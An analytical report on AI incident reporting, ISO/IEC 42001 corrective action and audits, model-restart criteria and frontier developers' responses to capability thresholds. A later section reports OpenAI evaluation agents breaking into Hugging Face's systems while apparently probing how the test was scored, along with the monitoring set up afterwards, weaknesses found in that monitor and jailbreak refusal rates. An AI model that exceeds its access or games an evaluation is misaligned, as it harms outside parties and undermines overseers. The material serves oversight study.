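Early reports are most valuable when other organisations use the same system. In the earlier example, 20 insurers share a model, and a fault adds about 10 wrongful denials a day at each. If one insurer discovers the fault and the other 19 hear about it on day 2 instead of day 15 and act at once, the earlier warning prevents about 2,470 wrongful denials (19 × 10 × 13).

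A report to a regulator helps other insurers only if someone passes it on. Under Article 73, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission, but its draft guidance contains little more than the words "Alert System" about what should happen next. The model's supplier knows who its customers are and could warn the other 19 insurers the same afternoon, so the insurer should call the supplier as well as the regulator.

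An early report can also be wrong. If the ambulance service found on day 6 that a dispatcher had overridden a correct ranking, the provider would already have reported a fault that did not exist, and other ambulance services might have switched off a system that was saving lives. The provider can reduce this danger by separating what it knows from what it suspects, and by correcting the report promptly. But waiting to report restricts the provider's own investigation. Until the provider has informed the authority, Article 73 forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later attempts to find the cause. Under the draft guidance, such alterations can include software updates and changes to log files.

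Lawyers may advise delay because a report could help someone sue. California's suit against OpenAI in November 2026 shows that companies have reason to worry about litigation after an incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps, but a claimant who obtained the report could still use the facts in it. Delay is also risky. If internal emails showed that the provider suspected its system on day 1 and reported on day 11, the provider would have to explain the ten days to a regulator and perhaps to the dead man's family.

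The strongest objection is that regulators may receive more reports than they can use. Partly for that reason, the Commission's draft restricts reports on fundamental rights to large-scale infringements. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) adds that it is difficult to assess uniformly what counts as serious. If the threshold is vague, a careless company may look safer than a cautious one because it reports almost nothing while the cautious one reports almost everything.

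Short deadlines make most sense for deaths and for faults that are likely to spread, provided the first report can be brief. For an isolated, reversible harm, a fuller report after 15 days is probably more useful than a guess after two days. Near misses are better suited to a shared database of the kind NIST recommends, where engineers can look for patterns and the reports don't add to the queue of urgent cases.

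## Correcting the cause, restarting and auditing the response

The insurer has stopped its model from denying claims, and staff now decide those cases. This protects new claimants, but it takes about 500 staff hours a month and leaves the fault in place. Before the model can deny claims again, the insurer has to find out what went wrong, fix it and show that the fix worked.

### Clause 10.2 step by step

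Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 lists what a certified organisation must do after a nonconformity. The steps below follow the text of the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024).

The organisation first reacts by controlling and correcting the failure and dealing with its consequences. The insurer has controlled the failure by no longer letting the model deny claims. To correct it, staff must overturn the wrong decisions and pay the claims. The insurer may also have to deal with further consequences, such as hotel bills that a family ran up while it waited. Corrective action is a separate step, in which the organisation removes the cause so that the failure does not happen again.

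The organisation then looks for the cause. Suppose 14 of the 24 errors in the insurer's sample involve a new claim form and the other 10 have nothing in common. The new form moved photographs of the damage from the page with the other details to a separate page. The model never receives that page, so it refused the 14 claims for lack of evidence. The sample covers one denial in 10, so 14 errors suggest 140 in the month, which accounts for the whole rise from 100 to 240.

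The insurer can test this explanation by entering the 14 claims again on the old form. If the model now approves them, the new form almost certainly caused the errors. In that case, restoring the old form would stop the extra errors within a day, while restoring an earlier version of the model would not help. A company that bought its model might find the cause harder to diagnose. NIST warns that poor documentation of pre-trained models hinders root cause analysis.

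The missing page is only the immediate cause. The web team had redesigned the form without telling the people who run the model, because nobody had recorded that the model depended on it. If engineers connect the page and do nothing else, the next redesign could cause a similar fault. Clause 8.1 requires organisations to control planned changes, so an auditor might record a second nonconformity here, besides the breach of the insurer's own limit.

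Clause 10.2 also requires the organisation to look for similar failures that exist or could occur. The insurer should check whether its fraud model reads the same form, and whether the web team has redesigned any other forms. It should also ask why the ordinary checks missed the 14 errors. If the checkers' screens showed the same incomplete file that the model received, those checks could not have caught this fault. Under clause 8.3, an organisation must review and revalidate a risk treatment that turns out to be ineffective.

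Knowing the cause makes it much easier to find the people affected. Suppose the model denied 270 claims outside the sample for lack of evidence on the new form. Staff could decide those again in about 68 hours, compared with 450 hours for all 1,800 unreviewed denials. They would find about 126 of the 216 remaining errors. The other 90 have no shared cause, so the insurer would need appeals or a wider review to find them.

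The organisation must next take whatever action is needed and review whether it worked. Before this repair, 140 of about 300 refusals for lack of evidence on the new form, or 47%, were wrong. A sample of 20 such refusals is enough to test the repair, if two errors or fewer count as a pass. If the repair had failed and 47% were still wrong, the sample would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. If it had worked and the usual 5% were wrong, the sample would pass 92% of the time.

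Finally, the organisation changes its management system if necessary and keeps evidence of the failure, the actions it took and their results. The insurer could add a rule that nobody changes a claim form until engineers have tested every model that reads it.

The clause's main weakness is that it requires an organisation to "evaluate the need" for corrective action, so managers can conclude that none is needed. They might blame a careless web designer, send the designer on a course and close the case. The standard requires corrective action to be appropriate to the effects of the failure, which gives an auditor some grounds to object.

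### Criteria for restarting the model

NIST's playbook advises organisations to set criteria for redeploying updated components and to decommission those that cannot meet them (MANAGE 2.4). It also suggests evaluating a system before deployment in conditions similar to those of real use (MANAGE 4.1). It does not suggest how much evidence is enough, so the insurer would have to set its own pass marks. The insurer could also add a staged return, tighter temporary limits and approval by someone who did not build the model, none of which appear in NIST's advice on redeployment.

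The tolerance of 1% of claims equals 10% of denials. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below some limit L, the insurer needs a number of reviewed denials, n, and a maximum number of errors, c, such that:

sum from i = 0 to c of C(n, i) × Lⁱ × (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05

The left side is the chance that a model exactly at the limit would pass. With no errors allowed, 29 denials are enough to rule out an error rate of 10%. But a fully repaired model still gets 5% of its denials wrong, so it would pass this test only 23% of the time. A better test allows up to 12 errors in 200 denials. A repaired model would pass it 80% of the time, and a model at the 10% limit would pass 3% of the time.

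Requiring a test with no errors makes more sense for faults that should never recur. A computer can check whether the model receives every photograph, so engineers could run 3,000 saved forms in an afternoon. If none showed the fault, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it affects fewer than 0.1% of forms.

Severe errors also call for a clean record. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 monthly denials are for houses, and the insurer wants to rule out more than one a month that leaves a family with nowhere to live:

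clean house denials needed = 3 × 400 ÷ 1 = 1,200

That is three months of house denials, during which staff would continue to decide them. The whole return might look like this:

| What the model may do | Evidence needed before the next stage | What the evidence shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, while engineers test it on saved claims | 3,000 new forms with no missing photographs | The form fault affects fewer than 0.1% of forms |
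| Propose denials, while staff decide them all | 200 live denials with at most 12 errors | Wrongful denials are below 1% of claims |
| Deny a quarter of luggage and car claims | 900 denials of all kinds with at most 50 errors | Wrongful denials are below 0.7% of claims |
| Deny all luggage and car claims | 1,200 house denials with no severe error | At most one severe error a month |
| Deny all claims | Three months within a temporary limit of 0.7% | The insurer can return to its usual limit of 1% |

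Reviewers count the wrong denials that the model issued, or would have issued if staff had not decided the case. The figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. Live denials matter because saved claims cannot reveal a recent fault. Although 200 denials arrive in three days, the insurer should probably wait a full month, since three days may not include a storm or a holiday weekend.

Starting with a quarter of luggage and car claims limits the damage if the diagnosis was wrong. House claims accounted for half of the 240 errors. The other 120 were in luggage and car claims, so a fault of the same size would produce about 30 wrongful denials a month at this scale.

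The temporary limit of 0.7% needs a larger monthly review than usual. In a review of 200 denials, the model would stop at 14 errors, and a healthy model would reach that number in 13% of months. In a review of 900 denials, the model would stop at 63 errors, and a healthy model would reach that number in less than 1% of months. The larger review would take 225 hours a month, which is a good reason to end it after three months.

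The insurer must write down the pass marks before it sees any results, and must not keep repeating a failed test until the model passes. A model at the 10% limit has a 3% chance of passing the 200-denial test on a single attempt, but a 15% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. After a failure, the insurer should find out why the model failed, or combine the new results with the old ones.

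The engineers and the head of claims can supply the evidence, but they have an interest in a quick restart, so the chief risk officer should approve each stage after seeing the raw results.

### What auditors check

Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether people follow it. The auditors must be objective and impartial, and "relevant managers" must receive the results. At the insurer, an auditor could trace the form fault from the first alarm to the last restart decision. But, like the reports under clause 5.3, the findings might go no further than the head of claims.

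An organisation that wants a certificate also needs an outside audit. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, describes the process from the viewpoint of Schellman, a firm that does these audits. In stage 1, which usually takes one or two days, auditors examine the management system's design and documents. In stage 2, which takes about one to three weeks, they interview staff, observe the processes and collect evidence that the system works as described. The certificate is valid for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each of the second and third years. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) also describes a three-year certificate with annual surveillance as typical.

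Certification bodies follow general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017) reproduces. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. One untested form change might be minor, but several in a year could show a systemic failure and so count as major. Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, it need only review and accept the client's plan to correct it.

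Each surveillance audit must cover what the client did about the nonconformities from the previous audit, as well as its complaints handling, internal audits and management reviews. If an auditor had recorded the insurer's failure, the next surveillance audit would therefore have to check whether the insurer had tested its forms as promised. The certification body can also visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint.

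ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets further rules for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). The final draft prohibits these bodies from advising their certification clients on AI management or risk management, and from carrying out the clients' internal audits under any name (ISO/IEC, 2025). It also requires audit teams to have technical knowledge of the client's kind of AI, such as image recognition or fraud detection, though no single auditor needs all of it. A team without this knowledge could easily approve a cause analysis that an engineer would recognise as clearly wrong.

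A certification body must suspend a certificate if the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the required audits. The certificate is then temporarily invalid, in most cases for no more than six months. If the client does not resolve the problem in time, the body must withdraw the certificate or remove the failing part from its scope. BSI's *Understanding the status of your certification* lists unresolved major nonconformities and refused visits among the grounds for withdrawal. The accreditation body UKAS can likewise suspend or withdraw a certification body's own accreditation, as its *Sanctions* explains.

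A company can lose customers when its certificate is withdrawn, but withdrawal does not force it to stop using the model. The insurer could lawfully keep using its model to deny claims after losing its certificate.

### Evidence of a process and evidence of lower risk

An auditor who finds a signed cause analysis and a closed repair order has good evidence that the insurer follows a process. Neither document shows that fewer people are wrongly refused. The two kinds of evidence can look similar in a file:

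| Subject | Evidence that a process exists | Evidence that risk fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A signed analysis blaming the new form | The model approves the 14 claims when staff enter them on the old form |
| Repair | An engineer has closed the repair order | At most two errors in 20 refusals for lack of evidence |
| Monitoring | A report exists for every month | Errors in 200 denials fall from 24 to about 10 and stay there |
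| Prevention | A written rule on changing forms | Engineers found and fixed a fault before the next form went live |

Auditors do assess results, but mostly against targets the client has chosen. ISO/IEC define effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. The careless insurer would be effective in this sense if it stayed within its 3% tolerance. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, makes the related criticism that ISO/IEC 42001 provides no score for how much risk a particular system poses.

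An outside auditor could measure the risk directly by deciding 200 denied cases again. At 15 minutes each, that would take 50 hours, which is a large part of a short stage 2 audit but a small part of a three-week audit by several people. The certification rules do not specify such a test, so a customer who wants one should put it in the contract.

### Mandatory audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the laws in California and New York contain no equivalent duty. Some AI laboratories already admit outside assessors, but only by voluntary agreement.

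The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the safety framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This disclosure is a considerable advantage over ISO certification, where the full audit report goes to the client and the public may learn only whether the certificate is valid.

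The audit still mainly concerns compliance. It covers the part of the Act that requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that chose lax thresholds could pass. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in another part of the Act, outside the audit's stated scope. However, the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor could examine whether the developer followed its own plan after a failure. Under the Illinois law, the framework and audit duties begin on the same day, so the first audits may cover only a short record of compliance.

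### Whether adopting the frameworks reduces harm

Nobody seems to have measured whether organisations that adopt the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 cause less harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited". *CORTEX* cites research by Biroğul on how adopting the ISO standard can improve governance practices and readiness for digital transformation. Those improvements may be worthwhile, but an insurer could make both and still reject just as many valid claims. Sigman's list of benefits, which comes from a seller of audits, includes stakeholder trust and a competitive advantage, which are also benefits to the company.

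Certified companies might have fewer errors than uncertified ones even if certification did nothing, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate. A better study than a simple comparison of the two groups would take 40 insurers that all wanted a certificate, choose 20 at random to start this year and make the rest wait. Independent reviewers would then decide a sample of each company's denials again.

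Suppose certification reduced wrongful denials by a fifth, from 5% of denials to 4%. The reviewers would need about 6,700 denials in each group, or roughly 340 per insurer, to have an 80% chance of detecting this. In practice they would need more, because insurers differ. Reviewing that minimum for both groups would take about 3,400 hours at 15 minutes per denial, which an industry association or a regulator could fund. Such a study would be far harder to run on catastrophic risks, where the desired result is that nothing happens.

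### What a certificate is worth

Although evidence is lacking, there are sensible reasons to expect certification to help. An insurer that knows an auditor will ask about the form fault next year is more likely to finish the repair and keep the records. A small business that cannot send its own experts to the supplier of a claims model can still check for a certificate. One audit may also spare the supplier from answering the same questions from 50 customers.

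The objections to certification are also serious. The client pays the certification body, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes as a potential threat to impartiality. Audits rely on samples, so auditors can miss a fault that affects one form among many. The client also chooses what to certify. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* gives a sample scope covering one platform used only by certain sales and marketing managers. An insurer could similarly certify its marketing software, leave out the claims model and truthfully advertise that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

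Buyers also need to check who issued the certificate. Accreditation bodies assess the methods and competence of the certification bodies they accredit, but an unaccredited certification body may have had no such check. Sigman complains that one organisation claimed to be the first certified to the standard before the final draft had come out.

A certificate from an accredited body, if it covers the claims model, is reasonable evidence that the insurer would notice a fault and work through the steps of clause 10.2. It is only weak evidence that the insurer makes few errors, so a customer or regulator who wants to know how many it makes has to ask the insurer for its error figures.

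### Records for judging a response

An outsider who wants to judge how well an organisation handled a worsening risk should ask for:

- the limit, the date the organisation set it, and any later changes with the reasons for them
- error rates before, during and after the fault, with sample sizes and the method of counting
- a dated list of who received each warning, what they decided and when the decision took effect
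- the test that confirmed the cause, and the results of the search for similar faults
- the number of people harmed, how many of them the organisation found, and what it did for them
- the pass marks for restarting, proof that they came before the results, and the name of the person who approved the restart
- a further measurement several months after the system returned to full use

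## What frontier developers did when their thresholds were reached

A frontier developer has to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, whereas the insurer can count wrongful denials. That judgement affects whether the developer can sell the model. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this decision in 2025 and 2026. Both added safeguards and delayed some work, but neither halted development altogether. Each decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

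### What the frameworks promise

| Developer and version | Main thresholds | Promised response | Who decides | Room to relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Planned safeguards, and a risk report every three to six months | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
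| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment | A safety case before general release | An internal governance body | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |

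Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

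The policy still contains two promises to delay development. One applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Neither promise applies in a close race against one careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. An insurer with a similar policy would switch off its model at 1% only if it led the market or if all its competitors behaved well.

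Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations. If it relies heavily on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, the risk report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, a standard the framework does not quantify. A Critical model could open up entirely new routes, so it needs such safeguards during development as well. OpenAI must also halt development of a Critical model until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet that standard.

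OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. Before relaxing its requirements because of a rival, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are useful, especially the public announcement, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the other two.

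When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies therefore left themselves some room to weaken their safeguards if their competitors did.

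A law that penalises a developer for breaking its own framework may not apply to these documents. OpenAI names a separate text, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under California's law and the EU code. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. A company could therefore depart from its better-known policy without necessarily breaking the one that a regulator enforces.

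### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science cannot explain most of the gap between the companies' scores and that level.

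| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could most easily borrow from older industries. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75% for its responsible scaling officer. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers objected to phrases such as "may consider" in commitments to pause development, because nobody can tell afterwards whether a company has kept such a promise. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

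The scores rate what companies had written down, and a company might act more cautiously than its framework requires or ignore it. The scores are also partly out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, so its 34% score does not apply to the current version. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, after events it had not fully anticipated when it wrote the existing version.

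### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with safeguards from the third of its AI Safety Levels (ASL-3). The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had the ability, but could not rule it out.

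Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, encouraged this caution. It allowed the company to deploy a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the company needed the ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment to confirm that nothing stronger was necessary. The company therefore had to treat a model of uncertain ability much like a dangerous one. The insurer would follow a similar rule if it stopped its model whenever it could not show that wrongful denials were below 1%.

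The safeguards included classifiers (separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content), rewards for people who found ways around them, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had these measures ready, so it could release the model with them in place.

On 14 May, only about a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company said the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get by defeating the classifiers than through theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. This is plausible, but a single thief who published the weights would make an unguarded copy available to everyone. Anthropic did at least publicly record the change and its reasons, which the SaferAI researchers found missing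 from some other revisions.

### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company fears faster research could bring on every other danger before anyone is ready. Under its current policy, models meet the threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation leads to a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

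The second test requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year triples computing power and triples the efficiency of the methods that use it:

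ordinary year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power

year at twice the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily have this effect, because they may run short of other things, such as computing power for experiments.

By February 2026 Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that the decision relied on more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. It also published a risk report, which METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed in May. METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence included a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought revealed little about the level of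 risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

On 8 July Anthropic revised the definition again. Constant or slowing progress would no longer meet the threshold, even if AI had made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The change was reasonable, because the company wanted to capture the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration and steady progress is weak evidence of one. But Anthropic was also narrowing a threshold while approaching it, much as the insurer might be tempted to redefine a wrongful denial once the rate had reached 0.95%.

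The next risk report came in August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, which gave readers little reason to suspect how close to two the private estimate was. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

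### Expected and observed progress

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its own findings on 5 November. According to a document dated 9 November on the safety of the new Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain. On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

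METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure, an index combining scores from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

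The interval includes values well below and well above two, so the benchmark data could not show whether progress had doubled. Anthropic's policy does not specify how certain the company must be that progress has doubled, and it requires only that a link to automation be "plausible".

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which makes the comparison harder still. If progress had doubled and other causes accounted for 20% of the increase, a rough calculation gives:

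rate without AI's help = 1 + (0.2 × 1) = 1.2 times the old rate

rate needed for a doubling = 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 times the old rate

On this reading, a rate of 2 would fall short of the threshold, because Anthropic has to compare it with what would have happened without AI. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. This disagreement among well-informed people suggests that the threshold is too complicated to work as an alarm.

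Acting on expected progress was still sensible. Anthropic needs time to improve its security before a more dangerous model exists, just as the insurer has to hire appeals staff well before the queue reaches their capacity. However, forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements.

The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists plans for this threshold, including ambitious security research, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and records of all critical development work, which AI can search for problems. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had carried out one of these plans in October by completing an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers.

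It is less clear whether the declaration triggered a duty to seek outside review. The policy requires a review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its declaration on future models and maintained that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. Read literally, the policy might not require a review until a later model crosses it. Anthropic could remove the doubt by having its next report reviewed anyway.

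### A delay of six weeks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei wanted time to work on security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security keep pace with development. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger capabilities.

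These steps went further than Anthropic's policy clearly required. Neither of the policy's promises to delay seems to have applied, because OpenAI had released a rival model only two weeks earlier and Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence of a long lead. The delay counts in Anthropic's favour, but nothing in the policy would have prevented the company from carrying on without one.

The effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities may be small. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone them by a median of two to three days. That is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks:

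2 ÷ 42 = 4.8%

3 ÷ 42 = 7.1%

One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learns to catch up. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could easily be wrong by a large factor. It also leaves out the benefit of the work done during the delay. If six weeks of security work prevented the theft of a model, the delay would have been worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by publishing what it had fixed by January.

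### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and let METR investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part. They seemed to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The danger came from OpenAI's own testing, whereas developers' frameworks had concentrated mostly on what users might do after release.

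OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which tasks could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also isolated risky tasks more strictly from the internet, so that a single breach should no longer be enough for a model to reach it.

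OpenAI previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a concern. If staff cannot conclusively rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

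Pausing is a good default, for the same reason that the insurer's model should stop denying claims if no executive responds to a warning. But an agent could do considerable damage in an hour, and the rule depends on staff carrying out the pause. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, which gives some idea of how much a competitor could save by not monitoring.

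OpenAI later reported that, according to its tests, the safeguards it already had for customers would have prevented the break-in. This is reassuring about the product, but it doesn't explain why the company ran a dangerous test with weaker protection. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state may well cite OpenAI's statement as evidence that better protection was available.

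According to a summary accompanying Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), two independent safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also spent three weeks examining the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

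### The first Critical model

While OpenAI was still tightening its controls, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Under the framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI reached this threshold less than 17 months after publishing it, although *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from 2025, had said that it "sounds extremely high".

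| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that Astra may be Critical |
| 18 August | Keeps its largest training run on hold and promises to revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarts the run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases it as GPT-6 Astra |

The whole process took 27 days. Readers of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) might have expected a longer wait, because the article had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. The framework is less strict and permits a release with sufficient safeguards.

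Whether OpenAI complied with the rule on halting development is debatable. It paused some of Astra's training and delayed other parts, but by 18 August some training and evaluation had met its new security requirements and was continuing. The company could say that those requirements were the Critical standard that the framework required. A critic could reply that OpenAI wrote the standard in a hurry, for a model it already had, and then judged its own compliance. The framework does not settle this, because it does not specify what the standard must contain or who outside the company should approve it.

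OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company considered Astra's release acceptable. To guard against people using Astra for attacks, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests, monitored risky accounts more closely and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. To guard against Astra taking harmful actions on its own, OpenAI trained it to respect limits on its authority and used automated monitors that can stop a task.

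The results were much better than for Sol, though not perfect. In tests designed to trick the models into forbidden cybersecurity work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeded would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (share refused)ᵏ

Sol: 1 − 0.59² = 65% after two attempts

Astra: 1 − 0.915⁸ = 51% after eight attempts

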